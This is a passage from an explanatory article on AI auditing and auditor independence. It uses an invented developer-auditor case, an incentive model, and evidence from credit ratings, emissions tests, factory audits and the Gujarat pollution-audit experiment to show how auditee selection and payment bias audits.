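# Self-regulatory bodies for AI auditing and the independence of AI audits

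## What an AI audit is and where the audited company can influence it

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or the company behind it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. AI auditing borrows from financial auditing, in which an outside accountant examines a company's books so that investors do not have to rely on the directors' word. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) dates modern financial auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Workplace safety audits have roots in the same century, when workers formed unions and pressed for ways to hold employers accountable.

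AI auditing is much younger, and in 2026 it moved quickly from research papers into policy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The company under audit (the auditee) commonly picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see, and has a say in what is made public. Much of the debate about AI auditing is over whether the conclusions of such audits can be trusted, and whether another body, run by industry or government, should oversee the auditors.

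### What counts as an audit

AI auditing and evaluation overlap, and people sometimes use the terms interchangeably. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), for example, describes a push for "mandatory AI audits, conducted by AI evaluators", as if the two were one job. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or the organisation operating it, and "verification" for confirming that one particular claim is true. An audit uses both. If a laboratory puts a thousand questions about dangerous pathogens to a model and publishes the score, it has carried out an evaluation. To make that part of an audit, someone has to state beforehand what score would be acceptable, confirm that the model tested is the one customers will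 get, and sign a conclusion.

Much of the published work called AI auditing does not meet the conditions for an audit. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine AI systems as integrated wholes, requires an independent auditor, systematic adherence to a standard, and an evaluation of risks at the level of the whole system. Most of the audits reviewed had no external, independent auditor, and over half of the documents did not specify an auditor's role. Work by outside parties is not always an audit either. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), developers sometimes hire third parties for special expertise or extra staff during intensive testing, and that work focuses less on judging whether safety claims hold.

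An internal review is a company's examination of itself. An advantage is that staff have access to the relevant material. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, judged internal evaluations more mature than independent ones. Two trade associations, one for software companies and one for insurers, warned the agency that mandatory publication would make self-assessments less thorough. But people tend to judge their own work more leniently, and Brundage and colleagues discount even formal "internal audit" departments that have some independence from the product teams.

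A certification is a statement, usually valid for a fixed term, that a system or organisation meets a named standard. An audit often supplies the evidence for a certification. It can also end in detailed reservations and no certificate, and a careful reader may find the reservations more useful than a certificate.

Social scientists also use "audit" to mean a kind of field experiment. In the best-known example Mökander gives, researchers answered job advertisements with similar fictitious résumés under white-sounding and black-sounding names, and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. Researchers can test an AI product the same way without permission. The company then has almost no influence over the result, but the researchers see only what any customer sees.

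Auditors also sort audits by who does the checking. In a first-party audit, the company checks itself. In a second-party audit, a customer checks its supplier, as when a bank examines a developer before licensing its model. In a third-party audit, an outside organisation that is neither a customer nor a supplier checks the company. Policy writers often prefer the broader term "third-party assessment". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) applies it to independent audits, private organisations that certify models, a single testing body, government approval before release, and embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside an AI company with access close to that of its staff.

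The term "third-party" is therefore less informative than it seems. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade auditors by who controls them. Self-review is the lowest grade, followed by review by a second team in the same reporting line, then by a separate organisation that the auditee pays. The highest grade is for an auditor that has enforceable rights of access and is appointed and paid by someone other than the auditee. They say the auditee pays for most third-party audits of algorithms today.

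### Why outsiders want audits

A frontier developer knows far more about its models than its customers, insurers or regulators do. Publishing information can only partly narrow this gap. A full account of how a model's safeguards work would help people break them, and details of how someone might misuse a model to make a biological weapon are themselves hazardous. Developers may also keep some of their most dangerous systems in-house, as Brundage and colleagues point out, and testing the public product would reveal nothing about those systems. Outsiders therefore need an auditor with inside access to examine the systems on their behalf and report a conclusion.

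There is also a commercial argument for credible audits, because they would let buyers tell careful developers from careless ones. A careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending much less on precautions, and buyers who cannot tell them apart have no reason to reward the careful one.

Secrecy creates the demand for an audit, but it also prevents readers of the report from seeing the evidence, so they have trouble telling a thorough audit from a lenient one. The company benefits from a favourable conclusion whether or not it is true. The sociologist Michael Power, whose book *The Audit Society* Mökander discusses, called financial auditing a "ritual of verification" that exists mainly to produce comfort. Mökander sees some good in this, because regular and open procedures can build trust between parties with competing interests. But Mökander also notes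 that safety audits can make accidents more likely if they become box-ticking exercises and create a false sense of security.

### Independence, conflict of interest and capture

Independence in fact means that the auditor's judgement is free of bias. Independence in appearance means that the auditor has no ties that would make an informed outsider doubt it. An auditor who owns shares in the company they audit may write an honest report, but readers would still be right to discount it. Another auditor may have no visible tie and yet soften a finding in the hope of keeping the client. Since nobody can observe bias directly, rules on independence mostly address appearance, by forbidding ties or requiring auditors to disclose them. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the professional codes treat independence as a yes-or-no question about people and money.

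A conflict of interest exists when an auditor has something to gain or lose, such as a fee, a job or a friendship, that could pull its judgement away from the interests of the people who rely on it. An auditor can have one without doing anything wrong. Capture occurs when an auditor, a standard setter or a regulator actually serves the interests of those it is meant to check. An auditor that has only ever had three clients, recruits from them and learned from them what reasonable safety work looks like could become captured without any bribe, even if everyone acted in good faith.

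### One audit from start to finish

Larkfield, an invented developer, plans to release a new model in the spring. In its published safety policy, it promises not to release a model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon unless "robust" safeguards are in place. Two large customers and an insurer want more than the promise, so Larkfield agrees to an audit. It can influence the result through its choice of auditor, payment, other business and personal ties with the auditor, the audit's scope and the auditor's access, publication of the findings, and the standards the auditor applies.

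Larkfield begins by asking three audit firms how they would do the job, and nothing stops it from choosing the one that sounds easiest. Choosing or replacing an auditor to get a favourable conclusion is called opinion shopping. AI companies are normally free to choose their auditors. The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select.

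Suppose Larkfield picks a small firm, Pell, and pays it directly, an arrangement known as the auditee-pays model. The contract fixes the fee in advance, so Pell earns the same whatever it finds. Brundage and colleagues consider this necessary but insufficient, because an auditor may still suspect that future work depends on a favorable verdict. Pell's small size adds to the risk. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate.

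Pell also has a consulting arm, which wants to sell Larkfield computer security services. Such non-audit services could easily bring in more than the audit does. Pell's lead auditor also used to work at Larkfield and still has friends there. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, tries to address ties like these with AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds many gaps in it, since its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman gives the example of an evaluator whose sister, still at the company, offers him a post at four times his salary during the evaluation.

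Next, Larkfield and Pell settle the scope. Larkfield suggests that Pell look at biological risk and leave cyberattacks for another year, test one version of the model, and finish in three weeks. Each limit may have an innocent reason, but together they determine what Pell cannot find. Pell's findings depend just as much on its access. It might query the model only through the interface that paying customers use, which is called black-box access. Or it might get the company's own test results, interviews with staff, and a version of the model without the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators of frontier models had only black-box access at the end of 2025. Even with more access, Pell may be unable to tell whether the logs it reads are complete and unaltered, because they come from Larkfield's own machines.

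Pell's staff get past the safeguards in 12 of 400 attempts. Larkfield wrote "robust" in its policy and gave no number, so Pell has to interpret Larkfield's own standard to decide whether this is a failure. If Larkfield had promised that fewer than one attempt in a hundred would succeed, the same result would clearly breach the policy. Companies can also shape the standard indirectly, by sitting on the committee that drafts the industry's rules. Brundage and colleagues warn that verifying a claim has little value when the claim is trivial, for instance that the company thought about safety before release. They want auditors to apply outside standards as well, but concede that frontier AI has no generally accepted criteria that are detailed enough.

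Pell then sends Larkfield a draft. In fairness, Larkfield should be able to correct errors of fact, and some of its corrections will be right. For example, perhaps four of the 12 successful attempts relied on a setting that customers will never have. But Larkfield can also use this exchange to persuade Pell to downgrade a "serious weakness" to an "area for improvement". Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor document the company's responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record.

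Larkfield's board gets the full report, and the public gets a shorter version. Some of the cuts protect the public, since a description of the 12 attacks would show readers how to repeat them. Others may protect only Larkfield, and someone who reads just the summary can't tell which cuts are which. As a partial remedy, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor attest that the company's summary is fair, and that an arbitrator or a standard-setting body resolve disputes over redaction.

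By the summer Larkfield has updated the model, so Pell's conclusion describes a system that nobody uses any more. Larkfield needs another audit and may not choose Pell again, which Pell's staff knew when they worded the first report. The prospect of future access can thus influence present findings, and Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 cannot address this.

### Who sets standards, who oversees auditors and who regulates developers

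Three kinds of body come up in this debate, and people often confuse them. A standard setter writes down what developers should do or how auditors should work, as the AI Evaluator Forum did with AEF-1, but writing standards gives it no power to punish anyone. An auditor oversight body registers, inspects and disciplines auditors. If Pell did go easy on Larkfield, this body could reopen Pell's files and bar Pell from further audits, but it would have no say over Larkfield's model. A regulator of developers deals with Larkfield itself and, depending on the law, can demand changes, impose fines or block a release.

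The usual example of an auditor oversight body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that the US Congress established in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. It inspects and disciplines the firms that audit listed companies, and it also writes auditing standards. Brundage and colleagues want an equivalent for AI. The lack of such a body also prompted Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, to respond to the White House's accord on AI by asking who audits the AI auditors. Desai has a stake in that question as head of a firm that sells AI assurance.

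A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body through which an industry writes and enforces rules for its own members. An SRO might set standards, police auditors, regulate developers or attempt all three. Companies can choose whether to join a voluntary SRO and can leave it, so its threats deter them only as much as they value membership. A supervised SRO answers to a government agency, its supervisor, which approves or reviews its rules and sanctions, and the law may require companies to join.

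FINRA is a self-regulatory organization (SRO) that regulates brokers in the United States under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have modeled their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI on FINRA, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). But they intend to launch it without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

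## How being chosen and paid by the audited company biases an audit

Suppose Pell's staff privately think that their 12 successful attacks on Larkfield's safeguards reveal a serious defect, but know that Larkfield will decide next year whether to hire Pell again. A simple model gives a rough idea of how much pressure this would put on an auditor that cared only about money. Most auditors have other motives, but the model helps show which features of a market make it expensive for auditors to be honest.

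### What an honest report costs the auditor

If Pell reports the defect, there is some chance *p* that it loses Larkfield as a client. Larkfield brings Pell a yearly profit of *F* from audits and *C* from consulting. A profit that would otherwise have continued indefinitely is worth its yearly amount divided by the discount rate *r*, the rate at which a business marks down money it will receive later. On average, then, honesty costs Pell *p*(*F* + *C*)/*r*. If Pell suppresses the defect, there is a chance *q* that somebody finds out, and Pell then suffers a loss *L* in damages, fines and departing clients. Silence costs *qL* on average, so Pell reports the defect when

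*qL* ≥ *p*(*F* + *C*)/*r*.

Suppose an auditor, Pell, earns $2 million a year from Larkfield, the company it audits. At a 10% discount rate, the relationship is worth $20 million. If reporting a defect has a 50% chance of ending it, Pell's expected loss from reporting is $10 million. If a concealed defect has a 5% chance of being discovered, Pell will report it only if exposure would cost at least $200 million. A small firm has far less than that to lose. If Pell's owners could lose at most $30 million, the chance of discovery would have to be at least one in three for Pell to report the defect.

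If there were plenty of clients and Pell could replace Larkfield in a year, Pell would lose about $2 million instead of $20 million, and the threshold for *L* would fall to $20 million. But there are few frontier developers, so Pell might never find another client of that size, and the remaining developers may hear why it lost Larkfield.

Having few clients also reduces *L*, because an exposed auditor mainly loses its other business. Suppose Pell would lose all its clients if it were exposed, and each is worth as much as Larkfield. The value of a client then cancels out of the inequality, and Pell reports honestly only if it has at least *p*/*q* clients, which is ten with the numbers above. A large accounting firm has far more than ten clients, but an auditor that works only for frontier developers may not be able to find that many.

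The model starts after Pell has found the defect, but a nervous auditor might not look very hard for one. It also assumes that Pell either reports the defect or stays silent, when Pell could instead soften the wording. The model leaves out delay as well. If discovery took five years, the required loss would rise from $200 million to about $322 million. Finally, it treats the firm as a single person. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, point out that even where an audit firm could easily survive without a client, the career of the partner in charge may depend on keeping it.

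Other omitted factors favour honesty. Auditors have consciences and professional pride, and an insurer might become suspicious if Larkfield dropped its auditor straight after a critical report. The value of *p* is also a guess. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues cite research showing that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, but concede that the evidence of harm to the quality of financial audits is only indirect.

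### Opinion shopping

The auditor in the model is afraid of losing a client, but a company can also get a favourable report by choosing among auditors who have no such fear. Suppose three honest auditors disagree about borderline cases, and each has an independent 50% chance of deciding that Larkfield's safeguards count as "robust". If Larkfield has to take whichever auditor it is given, it gets a favourable conclusion half the time. If it can sound out all three and hire the most sympathetic, it gets one seven times out of eight. The auditor it hires still reports an honest judgement, but the published conclusion is much less informative, and readers can't tell that there were two other candidates. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually give auditors access to private information under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They want standard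 terms of engagement that would prevent this kind of shopping.

Opinion shopping is easiest when the auditor can't work without the company's cooperation. A credit rating agency, for comparison, sells opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) explains that Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate practically every corporate bond on public sale in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. They can do this from published accounts, so a company gains little by turning down an agency it expects to be harsh. Sellers of more complicated securities, such as bundles of mortgages, can avoid a rating by withholding the information the agency needs. Auditing a frontier developer is much more like rating mortgage bundles, because an auditor that Larkfield shuts out has little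 to report.

Auditors can also compete for this business by offering a cheap first audit in the hope of a profitable relationship later, which accountants call "low-balling." Moore, Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a low price may signal willingness to accommodate the client, though the studies they cite have conflicting findings on whether low-balling makes auditors more compliant. In the model, a discount on the first audit does not relieve the pressure, because the profit the auditor has to protect comes in later years.

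### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Moody's began charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, for its bond ratings in 1970. S&P kept charging investors until July 1974, so for a while the two agencies rated the same bonds but only Moody's was paid by the issuer. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) compared their ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P until S&P also began charging issuers. S&P's ratings then rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which eliminated the difference. That rise cut the issuer's borrowing cost by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving about $51,000 a year in interest in 1974 money.

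A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the rise in S&P's ratings, because Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout. S&P's ratings also rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if the fee was the cause. The comparison doesn't show which agency was right, since S&P may have been too strict before 1974. Still, it is good evidence that changing who pays can change a professional judgement, even if not by much. A similar test for AI would need two auditors to judge the same model against the same criteria, with only one of them paid by the developer.

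Investors who pay for ratings can have biases too. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations use ratings to restrict which bonds many investors may hold, so investors looking for high returns also have a reason to welcome generous ratings. If an AI developer's customers or insurers paid for an audit, they might also hope for a particular conclusion.

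### More auditors can mean weaker audits

Legislators and regulators long hoped that more competition would improve credit ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this by examining whether ratings from Moody's and S&P got better or worse in industries where a third agency, Fitch, gained market share. Fitch's share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others.

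As Fitch gained market share, the older agencies' ratings rose, matched bond yields less closely, and predicted default less accurately. In one version of the analysis, where Fitch had a small market share, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as safe. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Opinion shopping is an unlikely explanation, since both older agencies rated nearly all the bonds anyway. Becker and Milbourn think that competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good name, which lowered *L* in the model and gave the agency less reason to protect its name.

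The result is open to dispute because Fitch didn't choose its industries at random. Becker and Milbourn tried to deal with this by predicting Fitch's later growth from its market share in 1995, before most of the changes they were studying. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the link with this problem in mind. Findings elsewhere are mixed. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of insurers' ratings in which the arrival of a second agency made the ratings more informative. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, finds that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after another competitor, DBRS, did.

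If Becker and Milbourn are right, auditors are under the least pressure when they have many potential clients and few rivals. Auditors of frontier AI have few potential clients, and many people want there to be more auditors. Brundage and colleagues, for example, want the supply to grow quickly without a loss of quality. More auditors would help in other ways, such as by spreading expertise, but if developers could still choose among them, the pressure on each one could increase.

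### Emissions tests

The clearest evidence on competition for lenient inspections comes from garages. New York State licenses private businesses to test vehicle emissions and fixes the price of the test, so they can't attract drivers by charging less. Most drivers want their car to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010, adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood. Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by about 0.09 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, this means roughly one failure in a hundred became a pass.

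Garages had a commercial reason to be lenient. Drivers whose cars failed inspection were 11% less likely to return the following year, and garages also lost the repair business of those who left.

Busy neighbourhoods differ from quiet ones in other ways, so the researchers also looked at cases where competition should make no difference. Some facilities test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbouring garages. Neither did the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to shop around. The effect was confined almost entirely to cars from before the 2001 model year, because the testing rules made it easier to cheat on those. These findings make the result hard to explain without leniency by the garages.

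New garages responded to competition much more strongly than established ones, although new garages with no competitors nearby were stricter than average. Many AI auditors are also new and have not yet built up a client base.

Competition was probably not the main problem, though. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies, based on an older type of test, which estimated that between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed passed fraudulently. One failure in a hundred per extra competitor is small by comparison. The researchers still found the effect of competition even though the state carried out nearly 7,000 checks on garages in 2010, some undercover, and revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

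A frontier AI audit takes weeks rather than minutes, and outsiders may read the report closely, so the evidence from garages applies better to cheap, compulsory audits that a company buys mainly to comply with a rule. Some employers may buy such audits under New York City's law on bias audits of hiring software. But the contrast between older and newer cars matters for frontier audits too. Inspectors were lenient where they could manipulate the result, and an auditor who must decide what "robust" means has a lot of discretion over the result.

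### Factory audits

Factory audits are closer to AI audits, because the auditor has to visit, interview people and use judgement. Many multinational companies send auditors to check whether their suppliers comply with codes of conduct on issues such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. Either the multinational or the supplier pays for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. When the supplier or its agent paid, auditors recorded 8% fewer violations, or 5.9 on average instead of 6.5.

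One large auditing firm carried out all of these audits, so differences in strictness between firms can't explain the gap. The analysis also compared each factory with itself over time, which rules out the explanation that better-run factories paid more often. The multinational nearly always decided who would pay, so a factory with problems to hide usually couldn't choose to pay for its own audit. Who pays therefore seems to affect the results even when the auditee has little say in who does the audit.

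However, Short and colleagues mainly studied other influences on auditors, and they did not randomly assign who paid for each audit. A multinational may, for instance, have paid for the audits it was most worried about and pressed harder for results in those audits. A randomised experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat avoids this weakness.

In the same data, teams recorded 4% fewer violations when one of their members had audited the factory before, so familiarity with a client may do some harm. Auditing experience in general seems to help, though with diminishing returns. More experienced auditors generally found more violations, and so did auditors with more training.

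Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found something similar in finance. Companies that had been with a rating agency longer had better ratings than comparable companies, but they didn't default less often. Either pattern could also appear when an evaluator tests every new model from the same developer. But that evaluator would also know the developer's systems better than a newcomer would, and neither study shows which effect would be larger in AI.

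### Bias without dishonesty

Psychologists who study conflicts of interest think that most biased professionals sincerely believe what they write, and that deliberate bias of the kind described so far is the exception.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at a large accounting firm five invented cases with no clear answer under the accounting rules. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the rest that they were working for a potential outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The study involved no real clients, and the auditors didn't have to defend their answers.

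The auditors also had reasons to guard against bias. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, and their consent forms were titled "Auditor independence and bias". But when the researchers asked them for their own valuations, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

For a second experiment, the researchers recruited 112 people and divided them into groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. The buyer and seller negotiated over the price of an invented company. Each adviser also wrote down a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned a bonus if it came close to a panel of experts' estimate, which was $14 million. The advisers therefore had a reason to be impartial. Even so, the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at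 $9.8 million. The advisers knew that their role had affected their valuations, but they underestimated the effect. The sellers' advisers thought it had raised their figure by $0.89 million, and the buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million.

The form of payment made no significant difference to these private valuations. Some advisers got a flat $9, some got a share of their client's gains, and some could win up to $10 of future business from their client. In a third experiment, all the advisers got a flat fee, and it made no significant difference whether they had chatted with their client or never met.

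This result fits poorly with the model, which attributes all of the bias to money. If acting on someone's behalf is enough to bias a person's judgement, Pell's fixed fee removes one temptation but leaves much of the bias in place. However, the experiment involved very small sums and only 56 advisers, so it can't show that a relationship worth $20 million would add no further bias. The study of S&P suggests that larger fees do matter.

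Moore, Tetlock and colleagues call the gradual version of this process "moral seduction", and offer it as a hypothesis about how Enron's auditor went astray. In the first year, an auditor lets through something at the edge of what the rules allow. The next year the client goes a little further, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was wrong. After a few years the auditor may be helping to hide the problem. The same could happen in AI audits. If Pell accepts 12 successful attacks out of 400 as "robust" this year, it will have trouble calling 16 a failure next year, particularly if the model has improved in other ways.

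They also suspect that people accept someone else's biased proposal more readily than they would make one themselves, but the experiment with professional auditors did not support this. Half the auditors made their own valuation before they saw the company's accounts, and this made no significant difference to how often they approved the accounts. The effect would matter for AI if it were real, because an auditor often starts from the developer's own account of why a model is safe.

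Unconscious bias leaves little evidence. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission held hearings in 2000 on whether consulting work was compromising audits, accounting industry lobbyists replied that nobody could point to a single tainted audit. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues compare this to asking for proof that smoking caused one person's lung cancer. An auditor who believes the favourable conclusion won't write an incriminating email about it. Investigators could therefore read all of Pell's correspondence with Larkfield, find nothing improper, and still not know whether its report was biased.

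### Does reputation keep auditors honest?

Defenders of the auditee-pays model argue that a sensible auditor won't risk its reputation to please one client, because its signature is worth paying for only as long as readers believe it. According to an analyst whom Becker and Milbourn quote, S&P maintained that "reputation is more important than revenues". The same reasoning underlies the ten-client calculation above, since the more clients a firm has, the less sense it makes to cheat for one of them.

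Some evidence supports this view. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of Moody's and S&P from 1997 to 2002 which found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, concluded that charging issuers gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, lower-rated ones defaulted more often than higher-rated ones. But this is a fairly weak test, because ratings can put securities in the right order and still all be too high. An AI auditor could likewise rank five developers correctly while passing two that should fail.

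Reputation can discipline an auditor only if mistakes come to light. A bond may not mature until ten or twenty years after its first rating, which gives an agency a long time to enjoy the fees from a generous one. Becker and Milbourn contrast this with share analysts, who make short-term predictions, and among whom other researchers have found that competition helps. (Investors indirectly pay those analysts, so speed of feedback may not be the only reason.)

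*q* varies widely among AI audits. If Pell says that the public can't get past Larkfield's safeguards, thousands of users may try within days, and *q* is high. If Pell says that a model Larkfield uses only internally is under control, or that a very rare disaster is unlikely, it could be wrong for years without anyone noticing. Reputation is the weakest check on an auditor for the claims outsiders are least able to verify, which are also the claims they most need an auditor for.

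To deter biased audits, the damage also has to affect the people who make the decision. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues doubt that a remote chance of a lawsuit can influence an auditor as much as a client the auditor sees every day. They also point out that the individual auditor's interests differ from the firm's, and that the auditor may even want a job with the client. If the bias is unconscious, a larger penalty may not help much, because auditors who think they are being objective see no reason to change.

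Finally, an auditor has a reputation with its clients as well as with its readers. Drivers in New York had no use for a garage known for its accuracy, but bond issuers have some use for an accurate rating agency because investors can discount a rating they distrust. Mählmann found that investors partly did so and paid less for bonds from companies with long agency relationships. But investors also accepted lower returns after S&P began charging issuers and raised its ratings, so they did not detect all of the bias.

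Larkfield's choice of auditor will depend on who reads the report. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has good reason to reject reports from auditors it considers lenient, which would give Larkfield a commercial reason to hire a strict one. If the main reader is an official who only checks that an audit took place, Larkfield has no such reason.

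## Taking selection and payment out of the company's hands

If Larkfield has no reason to hire a strict auditor, someone else could choose the auditor and pay the bill. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly. They worked with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India, to set up a market where it did not.

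### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court began requiring highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory in the study hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled air and waste water, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

The safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and no team could audit more than 15 factories a year. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. A factory that submitted no audit could be closed and have its water and electricity cut off.

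Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Factories paid 24,000 on average, and some people said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

The researchers sent staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements. Auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

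### The new system

The experiment covered 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for two years, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. The engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

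False reports of compliance fell from 29% of readings to about 5%. Some auditors still cheated. For particulates, 39% of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings at the same factories.

The factories also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the economists' own research centre, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

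Only the dirtiest factories cleaned up, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports changed behaviour where factories were likely to be punished. If nobody is prepared to act on an AI audit, better reports may not make the models any safer.

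### Which part of the package worked?

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They had too few factories to test the parts separately.

The results do rule out the explanation that the new system simply attracted better auditors. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance when it had been assigned to the factory. This comparison also counts against the idea that extra income made firms more careful in general, because that would have improved their work under both systems.

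The evidence is weaker for two other parts, accuracy pay and repeat measurements. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that assigned auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend. But all of these auditors moved to the new terms at once, so something else that changed that year could be responsible. Repeat measurements may also have had an effect of their own. Towards the end of the study, the engineers began checking factories that still hired their own auditors, and audit firms whose clients had recently been checked reported more accurately.

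Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can still make up the figures. If factories choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business even with checks. An auditor assigned for a fee below the cost of the work will not do the measurements.

The incentive model supports this. Random assignment and central payment reduce *p*, the chance that an honest report costs the auditor a client. Repeat measurements raise *q*, the chance that someone discovers a false report. If an auditor invents readings at ten factories, and each factory independently has a 20% chance of being rechecked, there is an 89% chance that at least one will be.

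When Gujarat reformed the whole scheme in 2015, it adopted only part of the package. Software now assigns auditors at random, and factories pay a fixed fee. But *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reports that the regulator had not yet introduced on-site checks. Nobody has shown that the reduced package works as well. Cost may be one obstacle, although Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the full package cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300.

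India's 2025 national rules go less far in some respects. They provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies may also hire auditors themselves, and that the rules do not address conflicts of interest arising from payment.

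### Is it enough to take away the choice?

Letting Larkfield pay while someone else chooses the auditor would be much simpler than setting up a new fund. Laboratory experiments can separate the effects of choosing the auditor from those of paying it. In *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, Pensamiento and Valdés had participants play firms and auditors. Each auditor saw imperfect evidence about whether a firm's practices were good or bad, then reported them as good or bad. Some firms chose and paid their auditor, some only paid, and some did neither.

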